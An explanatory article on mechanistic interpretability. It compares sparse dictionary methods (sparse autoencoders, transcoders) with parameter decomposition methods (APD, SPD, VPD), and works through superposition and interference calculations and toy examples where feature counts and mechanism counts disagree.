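# Sparse mechanisms or sparse features: two criteria for decomposing neural networks

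## Features, mechanisms and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure adjusts these numbers little by little until the network performs well on examples, but this doesn't produce an explanation of how the network works. To find one, researchers usually start by breaking the network into parts that they can study in relative isolation.

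*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) names single neurons, whole layers and attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, as the natural candidates for the parts of a neural network. None of these reliably matches one interpretable computation, so researchers have looked for better parts. Some take apart the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes an input, while others take apart the weights. Both groups prefer a breakdown in which only a few parts matter for any one input. But because the first group counts parts of the activations and the second counts parts of the weights, they can favour different accounts of the same network.

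### What a layer computes

At each layer, a neural network computes a list of numbers from its input, called the activation vector. A language model computes one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). A list of *n* numbers can also be seen as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a typical layer as a linear function followed by a nonlinearity. The linear function multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a grid of weights, the weight matrix $W$. The nonlinearity then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately, and these numbers are the layer's neurons. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Leaving out the constant that most layers also add, the layer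 computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx).$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs span. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind that does anything at all: whatever goes in, the output lies along a single line. Every such matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$, and it acts on an input like this:

$$(uv^\top)x = u\,(v \cdot x).$$

The dot product $v \cdot x$ is one number, which measures how much of the direction $v$ the input contains. The output is that much of $u$. Researchers say that the matrix reads from $v$ and writes to $u$. With $v = (1, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, for example,

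$$uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (3, 1) has a dot product of 2 with $v$, so the output is (4, 2). The input (1, 1) is perpendicular to $v$, so the output is zero. Now add another rank-one matrix, which reads from (1, 1) and writes to (0, 1):

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

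This $W$ has rank two, but some inputs use only one of its two pieces. On (1, 1), the piece that reads from (1, 1) produces the whole output, (0, 2). On (1, −1), the other piece produces the whole output. Bushnaq and colleagues point to this as one way that weights can have no effect on a given input. The nonlinearity can also cancel a piece's effect. On (−1, 1), the piece that reads from (1, −1) produces (−4, −2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), so deleting the piece would change nothing downstream.

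Splitting the same matrix by column is worse if most inputs lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two columns of $W$, each padded with zeros, are also rank-one matrices that add up to $W$, but inputs along either direction need both pieces, while the earlier split needs only one. Parameter decomposition searches much larger matrices for splits that use fewer pieces per input.

### Features in superposition

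A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \ldots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Part of the evidence for this model comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

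A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more than *n* features in such a space, which they call superposition. They trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80 percent sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

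Superposition causes interference, the unwanted contribution that one feature makes to the reading of another because their directions are not perpendicular. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The first feature is read as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are exact unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel and both readings are wrongly zero. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error over the two features is $2p^2$. A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an expected error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without, and sharing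 gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Three features fit into a plane in much the same way, along directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, with strength $t$, the readings for the other two are $-t/2$, which the ReLU sets to zero. When all three are active at equal strength, they add up to the zero vector, so no readout can distinguish them from an empty input. Interference is easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

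Superposition is one possible explanation for why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues note another: rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without causing interference. Elhage and colleagues also found that their small networks could perform some computations in superposition, so the term covers running more computations than a layer has neurons as well as storing more features than it has dimensions. They conjectured that the networks people use in practice are noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones, but cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

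### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features as overlapping directions, and only a few are present at a time, one can hope to recover the directions from a large sample of activation vectors. This is the aim of sparse dictionary learning, and its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents it as a way to disentangle features from superposition with no labels at all. The autoencoder is a small auxiliary network. From an activation vector $h$ it computes a longer list of numbers $z$, the latents, and from the latents it rebuilds the vector:

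$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in activation space, and the latent that belongs to it determines how much of that direction enters the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error the researcher will accept for fewer or smaller latents. Researchers mainly care about the number of nonzero latents, known as L0, but this count provides no useful gradient for training. Some later designs fix the count directly by keeping only the largest latents.

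Suppose again that we have the three directions at 120 degrees, and that the autoencoder has found them, so that they form both the rows of $U$ and the columns of $D$. For the activation $h = 2w_1$, the product $Uh$ is (2, −1, −1), the latents are (2, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is perfect with an L0 of 1. The loss is $2\lambda$, which is slightly above the minimum because reducing the active latent from 2 to $2 - \lambda/2$ lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. Autoencoders with this penalty tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

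In *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used dictionary learning to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions, which they call features. Shi and colleagues prefer the more cautious word latents, because the question is whether a fitted direction matches anything the network uses.

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a wider, sparsely activating stand-in for a densely activating block. Both kinds of dictionary are prone to feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent in a larger dictionary.

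### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, explained the basic move to the interviewer Filan, in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Flatten every weight matrix into a row of numbers, lay the rows end to end, and the whole network becomes one long vector in parameter space. Like any vector, it splits into sums of other vectors. The two-by-two matrix above becomes

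$$(2, -2, 2, 0) = (2, -2, 1, -1) + (0, 0, 1, 1).$$

The last entry shows how this differs from sorting the weights into groups. The network's weight there is 0, but both pieces have a nonzero value. Filan found it strange that a mechanism could be three times one parameter minus two times another. Sharkey replied that researchers can't presume which axes matter in a network and have to find them.

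The vectors in such a sum are parameter components. A component can have nonzero entries in several matrices, so it can describe a computation that runs across several layers. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, with zeros everywhere else. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition. For example, the matrix that places three features in a plane has two rows, three columns and rank two, but it is a sum of three rank-one pieces, each reading one feature and writing to that feature's direction. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, consider the same construction with five features and observe that standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot recover it, because they yield no more pieces than the rank.

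Researchers hope that some components correspond to mechanisms, the separate parts of what the network has learned to do. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The mechanism for this fact may involve many neurons in many layers, but they argue that it lies along a single vector in parameter space. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs, a researcher should be able to ablate the vector (remove it wholly or partly) without changing the output. This presupposes that networks have parts with separate functions. Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume this, reasoning that a network that used everything on every input could not be decomposed.

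Overlapping groups of researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, have developed three methods that follow this plan. Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which needs less compute and ablates subcomponents by random amounts. Adversarial Parameter Decomposition, from May 2026, searches for the most damaging ablations and is abbreviated VPD to distinguish it from APD.

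### What each method counts

Write $\theta$ for the network's parameter vector. For an input $x$, the two approaches rest on these sums:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \theta = \sum_c P_c$$

A dictionary method describes an activation vector as a mixture of directions $d_i$, and its criterion is that few of the latents $z_i(x)$ should be nonzero. A parameter decomposition instead describes the weights as a sum of components $P_c$, few of which should be needed for the network to give the same output on $x$.

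The sum on the left changes with every input, while the sum on the right stays the same and only the set of components that matter changes. "Active" also means something different in each case. A latent is active when its value is above zero, whether or not anything later in the network depends on it. A component is active when removing it would alter the output, so it can produce large numbers and still be inactive, as on the input (−1, 1) above. Sharkey told Filan that both approaches aim to describe a network with as few objects as possible, but that parameter decomposition describes the computations and a sparse autoencoder describes their results. Transcoders fall somewhere in between. They model a step of computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that they use functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to relate the description to the weights that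 perform the computation.

Either count can be low without the decomposition explaining anything. A dictionary with a separate direction for every activation vector in the sample would need only one latent to reconstruct each vector, and a decomposition with the entire network as its single component would need only that component. Parameter decomposition therefore also requires each component to be simple, which in practice means low rank.

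### Defining features by way of mechanisms

Defining a feature as a property the network represents doesn't specify which properties qualify. Elhage and colleagues considered three answers and were not confident in any of them. If every function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two features. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They wrote with the third answer in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that this is slightly circular.

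Braun and colleagues propose to find the mechanisms first and then define features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". By this definition, "cat or car" is not a feature unless the network has a mechanism specific to that combination. A property can qualify even if nobody understands it, and the definition refers to the network under study instead of a hypothetical larger one. They also worry that a neuron-based definition cannot handle features that take up more than one dimension. A higher-rank component could in principle act on such a feature as a whole, though they left the demonstration to later work.

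This shifts much of the difficulty to defining "mechanism". Braun and colleagues count components as mechanisms insofar as they add up to the network's weights, few of them matter on any given input, and each is simple. Bushnaq and colleagues note that these properties can trade off, so the researcher has to decide how important each one is, and different choices may yield different mechanisms and hence different features. Sharkey said in the interview that he had not decided whether there is a true decomposition to be found or only a shortest and simplest explanation that people prefer. The VPD paper concedes in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Still, the proposal ties the definition to something measurable, since a researcher can remove a component and see whether the output changes.

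## Why interference limits how many mechanisms can act on one input

Superposition theory suggests that only a few of a network's mechanisms matter on any one input, because computations that share neurons interfere more as more of them run at once. This interference is easiest to calculate for single directions, and we can then replace each direction with a small computation.

### Noise from overlapping directions

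Suppose a layer's activation vector has $D$ numbers, and every feature has a random direction of length 1 in that space. The dot product of any two of these directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$. Now let $k$ features be present, each with strength 1. Taking the dot product of the activation vector $h$ with the direction $w_i$ gives a reading of feature $i$:

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

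The sum on the right is the interference. It has about $k$ nonzero terms. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and the sum's typical size is $\sqrt{k/D}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{D}$.

Take a layer with $D$ = 10,000 that stores a million features, and count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the number of features that wrongly appear to be present rises steeply with $k$:

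| Features present ($k$) | Typical noise | False activations expected per million readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.14 | about 200 |
| 400 | 0.20 | about 6,200 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | about 159,000 |

With 100 features present, the noise has to reach five times its typical size to cause a false activation. With 200, false activations are as common as real ones. With 2,500, noise of typical size can cross the threshold, and it pushes the readings of about 400 of the real features below 0.5.

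Storing more features causes much less interference than activating more of them. Doubling the number of stored features to two million only doubles the expected number of false activations, from 0.3 to 0.6, while doubling the number of features active on one input from 100 to 200 multiplies it by about 700. A trained network could do better than random directions, for instance by keeping features that often occur together perpendicular, but it can't keep every combination perpendicular once it has many more features than dimensions.

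### From directions to circuits

A network must also compute with the features it reads. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, therefore replaced each feature with a circuit, a small neural network that performs its own task. They asked how many circuits fit into one large network if only a few are active on any input.

Each of their $T$ circuits keeps $d$ internal variables in its residual stream, the running activation vector that successive layers read from and add to. The large network's residual stream has $D$ dimensions, too few to give every circuit $d$ of its own. Each circuit instead gets a random $d$-dimensional subspace, which a matrix $E_t$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 describes. If $a_t$ is the list of circuit $t$'s internal variables, the large network's activation vector is approximately $\sum_t E_t a_t$. Multiplying it by the transpose of $E_t$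 recovers the variables of circuit $t$, plus interference:

$$E_t^\top \sum_s E_s a_s = a_t + \sum_{s \neq t} E_t^\top E_s\, a_s.$$

This has the same form as the reading of a single feature. The entries of $E_t^\top E_s$ have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{D}$. Only active circuits contribute to the sum, because the variables of inactive circuits are all zero. The circuit's own variables come back exactly, whatever their values and however many are nonzero, because its $d$ directions are perpendicular to one another.

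The extra active variables do add noise to other circuits. If each variable in an active circuit has a size of about 1, the noise on any reading is about $\sqrt{kd/D}$, where $k$ is now the number of active circuits. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, ten active circuits with ten variables each produce a noise of 0.1, the same as 100 separate features. Strictly speaking, then, interference limits the product $kd$. For circuits of a known width, this limits how many can be active, but it doesn't require sparsity inside them.

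The circuits also have to share neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel assigned each neuron of a small circuit to several neurons of the large network and averaged over the copies, so that errors in a few copies would do little harm. They concluded that the large network needs about $kTn$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of parameters in one circuit. For a given number of active circuits, the total number of circuits that fit therefore scales with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons.

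### Noise over several layers

The 2024 calculation holds for one layer but underestimates how much errors build up over several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) traced the problem to the inactive circuits. An inactive circuit's variables are zero, but its weights are still part of the network and process any noise that reaches them. Unless something suppresses it, the noise grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network has.

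Their corrected construction uses a plain stack of layers with $D$ neurons each, without a residual stream. It copies every circuit neuron into several network neurons. Neurons of the same circuit never share a copy, and neurons of different circuits share at most one. The construction also reshuffles the assignments at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other. From the second layer on, each weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit:

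$$W^{l} = \sum_t E_t^{l}\, w_t^{l}\, U_t^{l-1}.$$

Here $U_t^{l-1}$ recovers the circuit's variables by averaging over the copies, $w_t^{l}$ is the circuit's own small weight matrix, and $E_t^{l}$ copies the results to the neurons assigned to the circuit in the next layer.

The construction assumes that only a few circuits are active, so that $kd$ is far below $D$; that the variables of an inactive circuit are all zero; that small amounts of noise don't affect inactive circuits; and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Linsefors and Bushnaq think a more complicated construction could do without the exact zeros and the uncorrelated weights, but inactive circuits do need to tolerate noise. If the noise is small, a neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays on the flat part of its ReLU and outputs zero, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit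 is using.

Suppose the signal in each active circuit has size 1. In the first layer, the active circuits spill over into the inactive ones, giving each of them a mean squared error of about $kd/D$. In the next layer, about $T$ inactive circuits pass this error on to each active circuit, and the average overlap between two circuits scales each contribution by $d/D$. The mean squared error in an active circuit is therefore

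$$T \cdot \frac{d}{D} \cdot \frac{kd}{D} = \frac{kTd^2}{D^2}.$$

Every further layer adds the same amount again. The error in the inactive circuits doesn't accumulate, because the ReLUs keep clearing it away.

For a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10,000 circuits of width 10, ten of them active, these formulas give a typical spillover error of 0.1 in the first layer, 0.32 in the second and 0.55 in the fourth. Without suppression, the error would be as large as the signal by the third layer and three times larger by the fourth.

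Average errors can hide a few circuits that fail badly. Requiring every circuit to work on every input, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, Linsefors and Bushnaq arrive at a maximum of

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{k^2 d^2}.$$

By this estimate, a network holding $T$ circuits can run about $D/(d\sqrt{T})$ of them on one input. The network in the example can run about ten, but if it held four times as many circuits, it could run only five. It could hold 1,000 circuits if each had its own neurons, and sharing neurons no longer lets it hold more than that once about 32 are active at once. These estimates assume that interference is random, whereas VPD uses adversarial ablations, which search for combinations that make small contributions add up.

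A layer can hold the variables of about $\frac{1}{d}e^{D/(8kd)}$ circuits if it doesn't compute on them, so its storage capacity grows exponentially with width. Doubling the width of the example network to 20,000 would raise this capacity from about 27,000 circuits to about seven billion, but would raise the number of circuits it could run in superposition only from 10,000 to 40,000.

A simpler argument also rules out exponential growth in the number of computations. A matrix with $D^2$ weights can't hold enough information to specify more than about $D^2/d^2$ independent circuits that need $d^2$ weights each. Bushnaq and Mendel write that there is no superposition in parameter space, meaning that a network can't have more distinct mechanisms than parameters, even though an activation vector can represent more features than it has dimensions.

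If real networks resembled this construction, parameter decomposition would be a natural way to decompose them. The construction's weights are a sum of one vector per circuit, and few of these vectors matter on any input. Each vector is also simple, because a circuit's term in a weight matrix passes everything through $d$ numbers and so has rank at most $d$. Braun and colleagues cite this theory as grounds for expecting components to have low rank or occupy few layers.

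### Two kinds of density

The theory allows "dense features" in one sense of the phrase, where a circuit uses many nonzero variables whenever it is active. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) builds circuits of this type, each of which rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle when an on-off indicator is 1. Both coordinates of the vector are normally nonzero, and neither means much alone. But each circuit performs only one operation and is off for most inputs. The theory requires the rotation to be rare. It does not require the coordinates to be sparse while the circuit is running.

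"Dense" can also describe a feature that is present on most inputs. A language model might track how far into a text it is, for instance. Storing such a feature in superposition would add interference on nearly every input. Suppose the layer from the first calculation has to represent 500 permanent features of strength 1 in addition to the 100 that vary with the input. If all of them overlap, the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.24, and about 21,000 of a million readings are false. If the permanent features get 500 perpendicular dimensions of their own, the others share the remaining 9,500. The noise then barely changes, and the expected number of false activations stays below one.

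A separate subspace is therefore an efficient solution for a moderate number of permanent features, although each takes up a dimension. The calculation doesn't show that trained networks use this solution. Parameter decomposition can also accommodate a mechanism that acts on every input, which adds one to each input's count of active mechanisms. Braun and colleagues treat the biases (the constants added at each layer) as a single component that is always active.

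### Sparsity in models of logic gates

The work on circuits generalises an earlier model in which the sparsity condition does apply to features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a layer can compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features, each either 0 or 1. A single neuron can handle one pair, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ equals 1 only when both features are present. But with 1,000 features, a separate neuron for each pair would require a layer of 499,500 neurons.

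Their alternative connects every neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether two particular features are both present, one averages over all the neurons connected to both. If only a few features are present in total, few of these neurons respond for some other reason, so the average is close to the right answer. The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than any power of $m$ if each feature arrives on its own input line, and roughly as the square root of $m$ if the features already overlap.

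Errors would again build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the logic layers with layers that reduce the noise. A network of width about $m^{2/3}k^2$ can then carry out a long sequence of logic operations on $m$ features, where $k$ is the largest number present at once, at the input or at any intermediate step. In the appendix, $k$ can grow roughly as the cube root of the width, which would be about 22 for a width of 10,000. This limit is stricter than the 100 features in the calculation above, partly because computing creates new features. For example, 20 features that are present together produce 190 true pairwise ANDs.

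In this model, each active unit is a single yes-or-no feature, so it has no internal structure that could be dense. Bushnaq and Mendel also require that few units are active, but they allow a unit to be any small network. Their result therefore supports counting mechanisms more directly than counting features, although a mechanism that handles a single feature satisfies both criteria.

Hänni and colleagues write that it seems open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and they don't claim that these features are sparse enough for their model. They also prove that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a sufficiently wide, untrained layer with random weights. A researcher could thus find a direction for "French and about dogs" in a network that doesn't use that combination. They therefore urge caution about how many of the features found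 by sparse autoencoders a network uses.

### Are trained networks built this way?

These constructions show that a network can run many circuits in superposition if few are active at a time, but not that training produces such a network. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved lower bounds on the neurons and parameters required, but these bounds don't show that a real network operates near its limits, and a network with spare capacity would not need sparsely active circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel say they don't know whether real data are sparse in a way that would make such circuits worth learning.

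In the first practical test, *Rotations in Superposition* used hand-set weights to fit 557 rotation circuits of width 4 into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, which would hold only 250 if the circuits shared no neurons. With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of its five rotations. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 beat the guess for two rotations, but with three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it on its first rotation.

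The errors grew faster than the theory predicted because the formulas assume that noise never switches on a neuron that only inactive circuits use. Once it did, these neurons let through more noise, which switched on further neurons. In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers says the theory works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. For this network that means fewer than 250 circuits, which is the number that would fit if circuits shared no neurons. By the same criterion, a network ten times wider could hold up to 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory for large networks, but it shows that the number of circuits a network can hold can be far below $D^2/d^2$, which is 62,500 here.

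Interference may not be the only limit. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a construction that works on a different principle and produces no noise. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a version that runs 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. Even this version works only when a single circuit is active at a time, which suggests that sparse activity could be necessary for reasons other than noise.

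There is less evidence from trained networks. Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that each circuit will use a small subset of the neurons, since every connection that lets signal through also lets noise through. Linsefors trained small networks with a single computing layer and found no such pattern. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the conditions in a later layer, each circuit connected to only a few neurons, as predicted. But she calls the experiments unfinished and thinks their training objective was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

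*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the task of computing every pairwise AND and describes dense circuits in a toy model, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights. This is evidence against using those constructions to describe what networks learn. It is weaker evidence against the argument about depth, because the task needs only one layer, and the noise returning from inactive circuits first appears in the second layer.

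The most obvious prediction of the construction, that most neurons are at zero on any input, appears to fail in large networks. Neurons in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, are active about 20 percent of the time. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that two neurons can suppress noise together. The combination $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is flat below 0 and above 1, so it can block noise while both neurons are active. This makes the theory compatible with the GPT-2 figure, but it also means that measuring the activity of individual neurons can no longer test the theory.

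Hänni and colleagues mention an observation that fits better, though they consider it weak evidence. Small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 Small often leave the output almost the same, as they would if later layers were correcting errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used ordinary neurons to repeat an earlier case study that had used cross-layer transcoders, and got similar results. This agrees with the prediction that a circuit uses few neurons, but it would be just as unsurprising if the model had little superposition among its computations.

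Parameter decomposition is a more direct way to count mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found 9,972 subcomponents that mattered on at least some inputs. On average, 205 of them, about 2 percent, mattered at any one position in a text. The mechanisms this method finds are sparse partly because its training rewards sparsity.

The total number of live subcomponents is more informative, and no layer had more than 3,709. Each layer contains six decomposed matrices with a rank of at most 768, so 4,608 rank-one pieces could reproduce any layer exactly without superposition. Some matrices may still have more pieces than their rank, and the method can merge several circuits into one subcomponent, as could happen to the 64 circuits in the ping pong construction. Taken at face value, though, the counts are far below the theoretical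 maximum. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq describes a similar impression from very early work on models like GPT-2 Small, that a layer rarely seems to have more rank-one circuit pieces than neurons. He doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight.

If that is right, interference may not be the main reason few mechanisms matter on a given input. Most of what a language model has learned is irrelevant to any particular sentence, so most mechanisms would be inactive even if each had its own neurons. It would still make sense to look for sparse mechanisms, but the limits derived above would explain less about why networks have them.

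A low count would also make it harder to explain how language models remember so many facts. *Rotations in Superposition* speculates that several facts could share one mechanism. For example, the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France both require the answer "Paris", so a model could handle them with one shared lookup instead of two independent circuits. There could then be far fewer mechanisms than facts, and two quite different sentences could activate the same mechanism.

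## Cases where feature counts and mechanism counts disagree

If several facts share one lookup, a network can represent many features and handle them all with a single mechanism. It can also use several mechanisms to handle a single feature. A few parts of a network seem to be in use almost all the time, so they are dense whether one counts features or mechanisms.

### One linear map, ever more latents

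Braun and colleagues imagine a layer that only multiplies a *d*-dimensional activation by a fixed matrix. They argue that a transcoder could keep lowering its loss by adding narrower latents, whereas parameter decomposition would produce one *d*-dimensional component.

Take *d* = 2, let $W$ be any invertible two-by-two matrix, and suppose the layer receives four inputs of length 1, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees:

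$$p_1 = (1, 0), \quad p_2 = (0.71, 0.71), \quad p_3 = (0, 1), \quad p_4 = (-0.71, 0.71).$$

A transcoder with three latents can reproduce this layer exactly. The latents read from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and each writes $W$'s output for its direction. The inputs $p_1$ and $p_3$ activate one latent each, while $p_2$ and $p_4$ activate two, so the average L0 is 1.5. With four latents, one per input, the average L0 falls to 1. Each latent then has a threshold of 0.71, the dot product between neighbouring inputs, which keeps it at zero on the other three inputs. The sparsity penalty also falls, because the total strength of the latents on $p_2$ drops from 1.41 to 1.

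If the inputs pointed in a hundred directions, a hundred latents would again give an L0 of 1. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses an idealised dictionary and finds that, with enough latents, there is always an optimal solution that uses one latent per datapoint. Datapoints that lie on the same ray from the dictionary's constant term can share a latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four ever became active, one for each arm.

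Splitting the weights has the opposite effect. In a plane, a rank-one piece of $W$ contributes nothing only when the input is perpendicular to the direction the piece reads from. At most one of the four inputs can be perpendicular to that direction, so at least three inputs need each piece. Two pieces that read from (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to $W$, and the average input needs 1.5 of them. Four pieces, one aligned with each input, also add up to $W$ if each has half the strength it would need to reproduce $W$'s output for its input alone, but then every input needs three pieces.

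| Description of the layer | Parts in total | Parts active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, three latents | 3 | 1.5 |
| Transcoder, four latents | 4 | 1 |
| Four rank-one pieces of $W$ | 4 | 3 |
| Two rank-one pieces of $W$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| One rank-two component | 1 | 1 |

The transcoder can gain from splitting because its thresholds, which the layer itself lacks, turn a latent off on neighbouring inputs, whereas a piece of the weights is inactive only if it has no effect on the output. One could try to get around this by giving each of the four aligned pieces its full strength and keeping only the matching piece on each input. The output would be correct, but the pieces would add up to $2W$ instead of $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that VPD also penalises such a split by switching supposedly unused pieces back on. On $p_1$, switching on the piece for $p_2$ changes the output from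 $W(1, 0)$ to $W(1.5, 0.5)$, which is too large and points in the wrong direction. When they gave VPD more subcomponents on a language model, the number it used barely changed.

Splitting latents also makes the connections between layers harder to describe. A dictionary of 100 latents on each side of the layer gives up to 10,000 connection strengths to list, although four weights specify the whole map.

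Whether a single component is the best description depends on the inputs. If they lay on only two lines, as in Dorrell's cross, two rank-one pieces could handle one line each, and every input would need only one piece, which is simpler than the rank-two component. With our four directions, the choice is close because the single component uses fewer components per input, but the two pieces have a lower average rank per input (1.5 against 2). As the inputs spread over more directions, almost all of them need both pieces, so splitting the component has no advantage. Braun and colleagues' conclusion holds for a layer whose inputs fill the space, but not for every linear map.

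### One direction, several computations

Now suppose that several computations read the same feature. Let $f$ be 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise. Three neurons use it for different purposes, say to favour French spelling, French punctuation and French names, and each has a blocking feature $b_i$ that can switch it off:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - b_i), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

If the four features vary independently, it is reasonable to assume that a dictionary has one latent for each, since Dorrell finds that such features easily satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary. The weights form a 3 × 4 matrix. Splitting it by row gives three pieces, one per computation, each of which reads $f - b_i$ and writes to neuron $i$. Splitting it by column gives four pieces, one per feature.

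| Features present | Active latents | Pieces needed, split by computation | Pieces needed, split by feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $f$ and one blocker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $f$ and two blockers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $f$ and all three blockers | 4 | 0 | 3 |

On a French text with no blockers, one feature is present and three computations run. Each blocker adds a feature and stops a computation, so the feature count rises as the computation count falls.

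The better way to split the weights depends on how often the blockers occur. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, a French text needs an average of 1.5 pieces under the split by computation and about 2.4 under the split by feature. If each is present less than about a third of the time, the split by feature needs fewer, because the three computations often run together and one piece can read $f$ for all of them. If nothing ever blocked them, a single rank-one piece that writes to all three neurons would be enough. A mechanism count therefore misses a network's separate uses of a feature when they don't occur without one another on enough inputs.

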